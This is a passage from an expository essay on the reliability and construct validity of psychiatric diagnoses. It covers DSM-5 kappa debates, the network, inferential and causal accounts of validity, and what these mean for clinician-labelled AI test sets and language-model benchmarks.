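Fluctuating symptoms probably explain only part of the disagreement. Patients in the DSM-5 trials also rated their own depressive symptoms at both visits, and their ratings were fairly consistent even though their clinicians reached different conclusions. The editorial reports intraclass correlations above 0.6 for these ratings. The comparison is imperfect because patients may remember their earlier answers, and because scale scores, unlike yes-or-no diagnoses, can differ slightly without counting as a complete disagreement.

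### The dispute over an acceptable kappa

Before the DSM-5 reliability results came out, psychiatrists were arguing about how much agreement was enough. In January 2012, Kraemer and four colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 for a diagnosis would be almost miraculous and that 0.6 to 0.8 would be cause for celebration. They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a 2012 letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott objected that psychiatric researchers had long treated kappas below 0.4 as poor. Spitzer and Williams had run the DSM-III field trials, where they called only kappas above 0.7 "good". The overall kappa in those trials was 0.66 for patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately. The letter concludes that ordinary clinicians can reach at least 0.6 and that lower results are a cause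 for concern.

Kraemer and colleagues replied that the older trials were too weak to set a benchmark. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials chose which patients to assess, and the organisers trusted them to work independently and to report every result. Selecting patients and a lack of blinding both tend to raise kappa. The samples were also small. Only three diagnostic groups appear to have had 25 or more cases, and four kappas of 1.00 were based on three cases or fewer. They added that an overall kappa means little when agreement varies so much between diagnoses.

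Another problem with using 0.66 as a yardstick for depression is that it measured agreement on broad classes of disorder. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, note that the DSM-III trials put depression and mania into one class of affective disorders. If one clinician diagnosed depression and another diagnosed bipolar disorder in the same patient, they would have counted as agreeing on the class. The published agreement figures for this class also differ widely. Kraemer and colleagues cite 0.59 from a 1979 report, whereas Boberg and colleagues give 0.83 from the DSM-III manual.

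These are good reasons to distrust the old benchmark, but they do not make 0.28 adequate. Clarke and colleagues state that the DSM-5 trials aimed for at least 0.40, and depression fell well short of that. The label for the range from 0.20 to 0.39 also changed from "acceptable" in January 2012 to "questionable" in the published results, while Kupfer and Kraemer described diagnoses in that range as having "acceptable but low reliability".

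Kraemer's side also argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They cited studies in which two doctors examined the same patients on separate occasions. Kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anaemia from the colour of the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations. Low agreement is not unique to psychiatry. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied that the skin infection paper had itself described its result as poor.

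A doctor who is unsure whether a patient's eyelid shows anaemia can order a blood test, but no laboratory test can settle whether a patient has major depressive disorder. Clinicians who disagree about that diagnosis can only gather more of the same kind of evidence, by talking to the patient again or asking the family.

### How the design of a study changes the figure

Many studies measure reliability by having a second clinician watch or listen to a recording of the first one's interview. Both then judge the same answers to the same questions, which removes much of what could make them disagree.

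*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* compared second judgments made from an audio recording with those made from a repeat interview, in about 100 women. For the DSM-5 diagnosis of female sexual interest/arousal disorder, kappa was 0.89 with the recording and 0.69 with the repeat interview. The two judgments differed for 5% of the women with the recording and 15% with the repeat interview. For this diagnosis, most of the disagreement between separate interviews seems to have come from differences in what the women said or how the interviewers asked, and less from how a listener interpreted the answers.

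Separate interviews have their own drawbacks. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* points out that a patient's condition can change between them. Such a change lowers agreement. A patient may also remember the earlier answers and try to repeat them, which raises agreement, or deliberately answer differently, which lowers it. Even so, separate interviews come closer to testing whether a patient would get the same diagnosis at another clinic.

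The difference matters for AI datasets, where several raters often label the same transcript or recording. In the worked example, all ten clinicians read the same interview. If all ten had said yes, that would have shown that clinicians interpret this transcript alike, but not whether a different interviewer would have drawn out other symptoms.

Scripted interviews can also raise agreement when two interviewers conduct them separately. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020), trained interviewers asked 60 people the same scripted questions twice, on average nine days apart. Kappa was 0.77 for major depressive disorder and 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder, the two common diagnoses that had such low agreement in the field trials. Of the 23 people who received the depression diagnosis at least once,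 17 received it both times.

The script doesn't explain all of that gap. Most of the 60 participants were university students, only about half had ever been treated for a psychological or substance use problem, and the interview asked about disorders at any time in their lives. The field trials drew on patients with current symptoms, many of whom had several disorders. The small sample also makes the confidence interval for depression wide, from 0.60 to 0.95.

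Hoyer and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.29 for social anxiety disorder, although agreement on the opening question about social fears was high, at 0.83. The diagnosis also required every item on a long list of further criteria, so one changed answer about avoidance or duration was enough to reverse it. Twelve people met all the criteria in one interview but not the other, and for nine of them the two interviews differed on a single criterion.

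A script also gives no guarantee of agreement with other scripts, as the pooled data on pregnant women and new mothers showed.

Study design also makes the newer ICD-11 figures harder to interpret. According to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, the reliability studies had two clinicians attend the same interview. In the largest clinic-based trial, with 1,806 patients in 13 countries, kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. Social anxiety disorder had the lowest agreement in the study by Hoyer and colleagues, so either figure alone would be misleading. Study design may not fully explain the difference, because the two manuals define the disorder differently.

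*Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies and obtained kappas of 0.70 for psychotic disorders, 0.65 for anxiety disorders and 0.60 for PTSD. PTSD had the lowest agreement in this analysis, although it was among the most reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials. For these three groups, between 84% and 97% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the pooled kappas are a poor guide to the reliability of any particular set of diagnoses.

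### A thousand doctors and nine written cases

In 2025, Boberg and colleagues used written cases instead of interviews. They asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose the cases from a list of 30 common ICD-10 disorders. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis, or a closely related one, about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

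Experience made little difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a gap that chance could explain, and doctors with more than 15 years in practice agreed with each other no more than beginners did. Agreement varied greatly by case. 94% of doctors gave the same diagnosis for the bipolar case, and 88% did for the depression case.

If 88% of doctors diagnose depression, two picked at random would both do so about 77% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the field trials, where agreement looks far lower, because the case was written to meet the criteria, while the trials took patients as they came. Clinicians seem to recognise a textbook case of depression readily but to disagree about the many patients who do not resemble one.

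Boberg and colleagues suggest that an alpha of 0.48 may be an upper bound on agreement in routine practice, since every doctor had the same, sufficient information. Their choice of cases makes that uncertain. Four of the nine cases described schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the doctors disagreed most on those four. The same doctors would have had a higher alpha on a set with more straightforward cases. In a real interview, a doctor can also ask about anything unclear.

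On one case, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. On another, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues had written both as cases of schizophrenia, and senior psychiatrists had confirmed the diagnosis. Under ICD-10, schizophrenia takes precedence when its symptoms are present, but many doctors apparently gave more weight to other prominent features, such as obsessions. The researchers had not told them to work through the criteria, so some may have used their ordinary clinical judgment instead of the manual's rules.

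The investigators describe their own diagnoses as points of comparison, not as a definitive ground truth. If a developer labelled the first of these cases with the doctors' most common answer, obsessive-compulsive disorder, a classifier that answered "schizophrenia" would be marked wrong even though that answer follows ICD-10.

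## Three accounts of what makes a measurement valid

When some doctors diagnose schizophrenia and others obsessive-compulsive disorder from the same written case, their rate of agreement cannot show which diagnosis is right. That depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what construct validity requires.

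Three accounts dominate the dispute. On the network account, a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations with other things, and researchers validate a measure by testing those relations. On the inferential account, researchers validate an interpretation or a use of the scores. On the causal account, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in the scores.

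### The network account

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests were easy to check. An employer who uses a test with blocks to predict how well applicants will work can compare their scores with their later performance. A psychologist who says a test measures anxiety has no such criterion to compare the scores with.

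Cronbach and Meehl, two members of the committee, proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some laws relate a construct to things people can observe, such as "depressed people sleep badly". Others relate constructs to each other or observable things to each other. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole system a nomological network, and required at least some of its laws to involve something observable so that researchers can test it.

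"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an invented test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition. Further studies can help decide between the two interpretations. In the example, the test also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

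Cronbach and Meehl's account of test validity also applies to a single verdict. The verdict "this patient is depressed" is correct if the patient has the attribute that the accepted laws describe. If those laws link depression to poor sleep, loss of interest, worse performance at work and a tendency to relapse, then most of these should hold for the patient, including any the clinician never asked about. The laws are statistical, so one failed expectation would not refute the verdict.

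On this account, an expert's judgment has no special authority. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The test treats numbering the dots in a figure as a sign of rigidity. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the researcher has no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test. If the test and the ratings correlate, they probably reflect something in common.

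A measure can even become better than the standard that researchers first used to check it. People once judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. But thermometers were more consistent and revealed more regular laws, such as stable melting points, and physicists later explained why they work. When touch and thermometer disagree now, people believe the thermometer. In principle, a classifier trained on clinicians' labels could likewise become a better measure of depression than the labels. Its developers would have to show that its outputs fit the network better, for example by predicting relapse more accurately. High agreement with the labels could not show this, because every improvement on a label would count as an error.

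The main objection is that psychological networks are not detailed enough to determine what a term means. Suppose a network specifies only that depression follows losses, disturbs sleep and keeps people from work. Grief and chronic pain fit the same description. Denny Borsboom, who developed the causal account, argues that hardly any psychological term has a network specific enough to single out what it refers to. Researchers have also done little to make the networks more detailed. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

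Cronbach and Meehl had already accepted much of this. They wrote that psychologists would be able to say what anxiety is when they knew all the laws involving it, and that until then its meaning would stay partly open. They argued that even a vague network gives a construct some meaning, which further research can sharpen. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it helps less with today's labels. If the network does not yet distinguish depression from severe grief, clinicians cannot use it to decide whether a recently widowed patient is depressed.

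The account also requires people to share a network. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who use "aggressiveness" differently. One means open attacks on others, while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. Similarly, two clinicians who draw the boundary of depression differently could each be correct relative to their own network.

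### The inferential account

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, published the standard statement of the inferential account in 1989 and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. Validity is therefore a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, and the same score can support one conclusion and not another. A total of 12 on a depression questionnaire may be good evidence that someone has recently had many symptoms, and enough reason to offer a longer interview. It is weaker support for a diagnosis, and weaker still for a decision that the person is unfit to work.

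Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out something important, as when raters judge students' engagement only by counting raised hands. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores. A science test written in difficult prose partly measures reading, so poor readers score too low for their knowledge of science. The same influence can be irrelevant to one conclusion and relevant to another. Tiredness from a chronic illness inflates a depression score, but including it might improve a prediction of absence from work.

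Michael Kane turned this into a procedure. A tester writes out the argument that leads from a score to a decision, lists its assumptions and gathers evidence for the ones that most need it. In Kane's example, the argument for using a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus had seven assumptions. Messick noticed that none of them covered the way the test adds up its points. A student can score high enough for calculus by being strong in some algebra skills while lacking others that calculus requires. A depression questionnaire with a simple cutoff has the same weakness, since someone with neither low mood nor loss of interest can reach the cutoff through other symptoms.

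Under this account, the verdict "this patient is depressed" is justified if the evidence supports that reading of the patient's answers, rules out plausible alternatives such as thyroid disease, and is strong enough for what the clinician will do next. A clinic might reasonably rely on the verdict to offer therapy but not to enroll the patient in a drug trial.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object that this conflates three questions that need different kinds of answer: whether a test measures what it should, whether anyone has good evidence that it does, and whether people ought to use it. A good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another. They write that an IQ test does not become a better measure because its use has helped society, and that accurate measurement does not excuse a harmful use. They also cite measurement researcher Gregory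 Cizek's remark that nobody has ever shown a completed evaluation combining all this evidence into one judgment.

Messick's partial answer was that bad consequences count against the validity of a test's use only if they come from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a screening questionnaire for depression refers twice as many women as men. If twice as many women are depressed, any resulting shortage of clinic places for men is a matter for health policy. If the questionnaire misses depressed men because it asks about crying but not irritability, the unequal referrals are a sign of construct underrepresentation. Years earlier, *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) had already treated whether a test is an adequate measure as a scientific question and whether its use is appropriate as an ethical one.

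The inferential account deals fairly well with consequences by treating them as clues to faults in the measurement. But it concerns whether an interpretation is justified, and a justified interpretation can be false. A careful clinician, for example, can have excellent grounds for a diagnosis and still be wrong. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* points out that people commonly take "valid" to mean that a test measures what it purports to measure, while the official consensus among test theorists is now that it means an interpretation is justifiable. An AI developer who reports that labels are "valid" could mean either.

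### The causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. On this account, its validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence of that effect or uses the thermometer well.

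On this account, correlation cannot establish validity. Taller children are usually heavier, so a bathroom scale would rank primary school pupils by height fairly well, but it would still be measuring weight. Borsboom and colleagues therefore tell researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores, instead of studying its relations with other attributes, which Cronbach and Meehl would have them test. For a depression questionnaire, that means finding out how depression changes the way a person reads and answers the questions.

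"This patient is depressed" is then correct if the patient really is in that state, whatever the clinicians think. If ten clinicians split six to four, one side is right, and if they are unanimous they may all be wrong. An invalid measure can also give a true verdict. A program that called everyone depressed would be correct about each depressed patient, but the patients' condition would have no effect on its answers.

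A drawback of this account is that many useful constructs may have no valid measure. If "depression" names a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, with no common state behind them, then a questionnaire has nothing to measure in this sense. The problem looks worse for helpfulness or toxicity, which may consist partly in how people react to a text. It also arises with school exams, because a single mark often covers knowledge from several fields.

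Borsboom and Wijsen concede that it is often hard to name one thing that an educational test measures, and that researchers often cannot be sure a test is valid. They see this as a problem for the testing industry, not a reason to loosen the definition. They argue that a test could still be useful and its use fair, but that people should defend it on those grounds and not call it a valid measurement. This position is consistent, but it means that "correct" would need some other basis for a construct like toxicity, such as conformity to a published definition.

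The three accounts can be compatible. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) compares Borsboom's view that validity is a property of instruments with Messick's view that it is a property of inferences, and some philosophers have concluded that the two views complement each other. A network can give a construct its meaning, an argument can justify a use of the scores, and researchers can add a causal explanation where they find one.

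### The kinds of evidence

Supporters of all three accounts can use much of the same evidence, though they disagree about what it proves. The usual kinds are:

- Content validity: the instrument covers the important parts of the construct and leaves out what does not belong.
- Convergent validity: its results resemble those of other, already validated measures of the same or a similar construct.
- Discriminant validity: its results differ from those of measures of other constructs.
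- Predictive validity: its results predict something outside the measure that should be related to the construct.
- Consequential validity: people examine what the measurement leads to, including effects that nobody intended.

Wallach and colleagues apply these checks to the measurement of text in a language model's outputs that demeans social groups. Their raters count particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. To check content, they consulted people from these groups and learned that their list had missed a pattern, calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A convergent check would compare the raters' counts with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns. A discriminant check would compare the counts with a measure of hostility, since a text can be hostile without demeaning any group. To check prediction, the researchers could test whether demeaning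 outputs occur more often when the user's request mentions one of the groups. One consequence they mention is that a filter based on the measurements might suppress what members of these groups write about their own lives.

According to Wallach and colleagues, developers who only compare an AI system's outputs with a labelled dataset are relying on a single, very narrow notion of validity. The labels also came from a measuring procedure, so they need the same checks as the system's outputs.

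Researchers can sometimes put rough numbers on validity. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share due to creativity is 36% (0.60 squared). That share would then lie between 36% and 84%, though the lower bound could be too high if the test and the laboratory task have something in common besides creativity.

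A very high correlation can also be evidence against a measure's validity. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a scale of attitudes to the church should distinguish churchgoers from other people, but only roughly, because some people attend without enthusiasm. A perfect match would suggest that the scale was measuring attendance. Similarly, a depression classifier that perfectly predicted who was taking antidepressants would probably have learned to detect prescriptions.

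### Whether depression and anxiety scales measure different things

Depression and anxiety are a hard test of discriminant validity because they often occur together. *ALIGNS* (Larsen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 85% to 90% of people with either condition also have the other. This could mean that the conditions overlap or that the measures fail to tell them apart.

Larsen and colleagues examined the anxiety and depression scales from PROMIS, a large set of health questionnaires supported by the US National Institutes of Health. They trained a language model, Llama3-8B, on questions from existing questionnaires so that it would give similar numerical representations to questions about the same construct. They then compared the representations of 31 anxiety questions and 35 depression questions. The average similarity was 0.751 among the anxiety questions, 0.775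 among the depression questions and 0.679 between the two sets.

A simple ratio puts these figures together:

0.679 / √(0.751 × 0.775) ≈ 0.89

A ratio of 1 would mean that questions from different scales are as similar as questions from the same scale. The ratio was 0.89, so the scales are barely distinguishable. Some questions from different scales are nearly identical. "I felt indecisive," from the anxiety scale, and "I had trouble making decisions," from the depression scale, had a similarity of 0.87.

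When Larsen and colleagues analysed the 66 questions alone, the questions still separated into two factors, roughly one for each scale, though the placement of six was doubtful. But when the researchers placed them in a network of 17,180 questions from behavioural medicine, most questions from both scales fell on one broad dimension, which the researchers call Emotional Distress. The network had two dimensions specifically for anxiety, but only a few of the anxiety questions landed there, mostly those in which people explicitly describe themselves as anxious or nervous. Whether two scales appear to measure different things can therefore depend on which other questions are included in the analysis.

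However, the model used the wording of the questions, not patients' answers. People who feel that their lives are empty may often have racing hearts, although the two statements have little in common, and people may answer two similar statements differently. Part of its training also taught the model to place related constructs near each other, which may have made the scales appear more similar. Larsen and colleagues report that an expert found a very similar overlap in patients' data, and earlier studies they cite support this finding. The result is good evidence that the two questionnaires ask about much the same things, but weaker evidence about whether anxiety and depression are one condition.

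The overlap between depression and anxiety matters when testing an AI system on depression labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have depression or anxiety. If 85% of the 200 have both, that is 170 people, and the other 30 might be 15 with only depression and 15 with only anxiety. A classifier that detects either condition and labels it depression would be right about 985 of the 1,000 people, or 98.5%, but only half of the 30 with just one condition. To show that a system detects depression in particular, developers need many more people with anxiety alone than an ordinary sample would include.

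### What a failed prediction shows

If a theory predicts that two scales will differ and they turn out alike, researchers may blame the scales or the theory. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for any failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the prediction.

Suppose researchers predict that people labelled depressed will miss more work than others over the next year. The prediction follows only if the labels capture depression, depression makes people miss work, and the absence records are accurate. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and Willard Van Orman Quine, who argued that scientists always test hypotheses in groups.

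Researchers can still narrow down why a prediction failed. A single failure counts mainly against the new measure if many earlier studies support the theory, and against the theory if the measure has a long record of success. Cronbach and Meehl thought most cases in psychology lay between these extremes. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with another instrument built on the same definition. If a clinical interview predicts absence from work and the questionnaire does not, the problem is more likely to be the questionnaire. If neither does, a problem with the definition or the theory becomes more likely. A researcher who changes the theory to fit the result needs fresh data to test the new version, because otherwise researchers could defend any measure after any failure.

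AI makes this problem more pressing by making measurement cheap. In *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), the economists Dell and Rambachan note that a researcher can now ask a language model to draft many sets of rating instructions for one concept, each drawing its boundaries slightly differently, and apply them all. The researcher can then discard the measures that don't relate to other variables as theory predicts, and testing several predictions may leave only a few. But they warn that this method is only as good as the theory behind the predictions. If the theory is weak, a measure may fail to fit because the theory is wrong, and a researcher who keeps only the measures that fit will miss the error.

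### The case for networks in testing language models

The three accounts lead to different advice about tests of AI systems. Of the three, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben favours the network account for benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use as evidence that language models have capabilities such as reasoning, in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026).

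Freiesleben objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute that causes its answers. Defenders can point to research that traces a model's behaviour to its internal mechanisms. Freiesleben replies that this research has clearly succeeded only for narrow things, such as the location of Paris or the addition of two numbers, and not for reasoning in general. Defenders could instead accept that benchmarks measure no capabilities, but he finds that too strict because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. If defenders say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour, they lose the causal claim, since doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another.

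Freiesleben criticises the inferential account for giving too little help in defining a construct. A developer can argue carefully from a score on a reasoning benchmark to a decision without defining reasoning. He notes that Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

The network account avoids both problems, in his view, and language models also weaken the old complaint about thin networks. Psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of long tests, whereas developers can easily run the same models on dozens of benchmarks. He proposes that they work in this order:

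1. Write down the network before building any test. For reasoning, this could start from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a number sequence and is related to working memory.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check its content, its agreement with other benchmarks for the same task, and its ability to predict performance in real use.
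3. Combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, and check across many models that it correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence.
4. If the results conflict with the network, revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat.

Some studies have found models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination the human theory does not predict. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because developers are only beginning to validate them properly. A model may, for instance, have seen the answers during training. But he allows that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a model than in a person, in which case the network needs to change.

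Supporters of the causal account have a good answer to part of this. Borsboom and colleagues hold that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, larger language models tend to do better on almost every benchmark, so scores on two benchmarks could correlate across models only because both rise with size. Freiesleben accepts that a coherent pattern of scores does not prove a common cause. He argues that a common cause would produce such a pattern, and that even without a common cause the pattern gives some justification for using psychological words.

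The inferential account is more persuasive when somebody has to act on a score. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs to know whether the score supports that use, and it cannot determine how many errors are tolerable from even a rich theory of reasoning. Most recent frameworks for validating AI benchmarks take the inferential view. Freiesleben expects the network account to need insights from the inferential account once legal and ethical questions about scores become more prominent.

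Freiesleben's argument is also limited to capabilities that people attribute to AI systems. His main objection to the causal account is a doubt about what exists inside a language model. That doubt does not apply to a depressed patient, and he grants that a realist view may be defensible for human minds. Someone could reasonably accept the network account for a model's reasoning and still think that a patient's actual condition makes a diagnosis true or false.

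### What someone who builds a labelled test set would have to do

Suppose a team wants clinicians to label 500 recorded interviews as "depressed" or "not depressed" so that developers can test classifiers on them. Most teams would recruit the clinicians, report how much they agreed and publish the majority label. Under all three accounts, that would not be enough to establish that the labels are valid.

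On the network account, the team should write down how it defines depression and what it expects the labels to relate to before anyone labels an interview. It would then need other data on the same people, such as anxiety scores, sleep records and a follow-up some months later. If the labels predicted relapse but could not be distinguished from the anxiety scores, the team would have evidence that the labels reflect some lasting problem, but little evidence that the problem is depression. Publishing the expectations with the labels would also let developers who define depression differently see that the test set is not for them.

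A team that follows Messick and Kane would begin with how the classifier will be used. If a clinic will use it to choose patients for a longer interview, the team's argument for the labels might depend on assuming that one recording contains enough information, that other clinicians would label it the same way, that the 500 people resemble the clinic's patients and that a longer interview helps those patients. The DSM-5 field trials make it doubtful that other clinicians would agree, so the team should address that assumption first, perhaps by having more clinicians assess each person. It should also look for groups whose labels are more often wrong. A different use, such as choosing participants for a drug trial, would need a new argument even if the labels stayed the same.

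Under the causal account, the team would have to show that a person's condition changes the label and that other things do not. It could re-interview some people after they recover and check whether clinicians who do not know about the recovery label them differently. It could give clinicians transcripts that differ only in the patient's occupation or dialect, which should not affect the label. It could also ask clinicians to think aloud as they label, to learn what they respond to. These studies are expensive, and they could show that clinicians respond to distress in general rather than to the specific condition.

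The same programme might be impossible for a set of comments labelled "toxic". If toxicity does not exist apart from people's reactions to a comment, the team could not show that it causes the labels. The team could still publish the labels, but would have to describe them as a record of how certain raters reacted or applied a particular definition.

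## Whether psychiatric categories name real conditions

Under the causal account of validity, "this patient has schizophrenia" is true if the patient is in the state that "schizophrenia" names. Psychiatrists disagree about whether there is any such state. Some think their best categories name real diseases. Others see them as useful groupings, as sets of symptoms that sustain one another, or as crude cutoffs on continuous scales. An AI diagnosis would have to match something different under each view.

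### Diagnoses as hypotheses about disease

From the 19th century, pathologists could confirm or refute a doctor's diagnosis by examining tissue after death. Psychiatrists tried the same method but mostly found nothing abnormal. Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed a substitute. Researchers should check a proposed diagnosis in five ways:

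- clinical description, including typical symptoms and triggers
- laboratory studies
- exclusion of other disorders
- follow-up, to see whether patients keep the diagnosis and have similar outcomes
- family studies, to see whether the disorder is more common among patients' relatives

Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia. They found that follow-up and family studies supported separating patients with a poor prognosis from those with a good one, and concluded that good-prognosis "schizophrenia" was a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. DSM-III later gave the two groups separate diagnoses.

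Psychiatrists now call such lines of evidence validators. Zautra (2024), in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*, lists 11 for DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of DSM-5. Six have high priority: family patterns, biological markers, impairment, diagnostic stability, course of illness and response to treatment.

Some psychiatrists still defend the original aim. Ghaemi and Ruffalo, in *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, equate validity with truth. They think schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder meet this standard reasonably well and many other diagnoses do not. In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), they write that researchers in the 1970s identified 14 valid diagnoses and that DSM-III expanded the list to 292, and conclude that the other 278 were invalid. This conclusion goes further than the evidence,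 because a diagnosis nobody has validated may still be valid.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo also reject usefulness as a substitute for truth. They point out that for much of the 20th century, psychiatrists found it useful to regard homosexuality as a mental illness. The example shows that a profession can find a false idea convenient. It is a weaker objection to people who define a useful diagnosis more strictly, as one that predicts what will happen to patients.

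For a realist of this kind, an AI diagnosis is correct if it names the disease the patient has. When a classifier and a panel of clinicians disagree, the patient's course over the next few years should count for more than the panel's vote. If a category fails the validators, there may be no disease for the classifier to identify, however closely its diagnoses match the labels.

### Valid diagnoses and useful ones

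Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argue that Robins and Guze's validators assume disorders have clear boundaries. Robins and Guze regarded an excess of the same disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence of a valid category. But height also runs in families, and no gap separates tall people from everyone else. Robins and Guze also thought that imperfect predictions showed a need for better criteria. But if good-prognosis and poor-prognosis cases shade into each other, no criteria will separate them cleanly.

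Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis valid only if it meets one of two conditions. A category defined by its symptoms must be separated from neighbouring disorders and from normal health by a "zone of rarity", where few people's symptoms fall. A category defined by something more basic, such as a gene or a change in tissue, must differ clearly from similar conditions in that respect. Huntington's disease qualifies because doctors can test for the abnormal gene. A disease can also qualify before its cause is known. Pathologists could distinguish Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from other brain diseases by its effect on tissue before anyone had thought of prions, the abnormal proteins involved.

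By this standard, even schizophrenia is not yet a valid category. Kendell and Jablensky still consider many such diagnoses invaluable because they inform doctors about likely outcomes and treatments. They treat validity as all or nothing, whereas usefulness comes in degrees and depends on who is using the diagnosis. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well, partly because it requires the illness to have lasted for some time, but a much broader definition is better for studying heredity. Both definitions can be useful, but they can both be valid only if they pick out almost the same people.

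If a diagnosis is useful but not valid in this sense, an AI can correctly judge that a patient meets the stated definition, but not that the patient has a separate disease. Knowing that a patient meets the definition is useful if people who meet it tend to have similar outcomes. The best definition may differ between a hospital ward and a genetics laboratory.

### The evidence against separate diseases

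Many patients meet the criteria for several disorders at once, as the earlier figures on depression and anxiety showed. The manual may have divided a single problem into several, or the disorders may be separate but share a cause, just as smoking can cause both lung cancer and heart disease. Overlap alone therefore does not show that two diagnoses are one condition.

Researchers have also looked for gaps between disorders. Kendell and Jablensky report that most attempts to find a boundary between related syndromes, or between depression and normality, had failed by 2003. Small changes in the definition of depression produced large changes in how many people counted as having it, which would be surprising if few people were near the boundary. However, statistical studies had found clusters of patients who resembled the textbook descriptions of mania, depression and acute schizophrenia. Kendell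 and Jablensky thought researchers had mostly not yet done the studies that could settle the question.

Genetic risks also overlap between diagnoses. Kendell and Jablensky cite evidence that the genetic risks for generalized anxiety disorder and major depression are very similar, perhaps identical. Today's genetic risk scores, which add up the effects of thousands of variants, predict an individual's diagnosis poorly. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), reports that people in the top tenth of genetic risk for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis. If 1% of the comparison group have schizophrenia, only about 2.3% of the high-risk group do.

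Biological tests also give little support to psychiatric categories. *Psychiatry's Second Validity Crisis* (Zautra, 2024) reports that the DSM has adopted only one clear biomarker for its nearly 300 categories, a low level of the brain chemical orexin in spinal fluid, which indicates one type of narcolepsy. Treatments are not specific either, since drugs and psychotherapies generally work across many diagnoses (Aftab, *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*).

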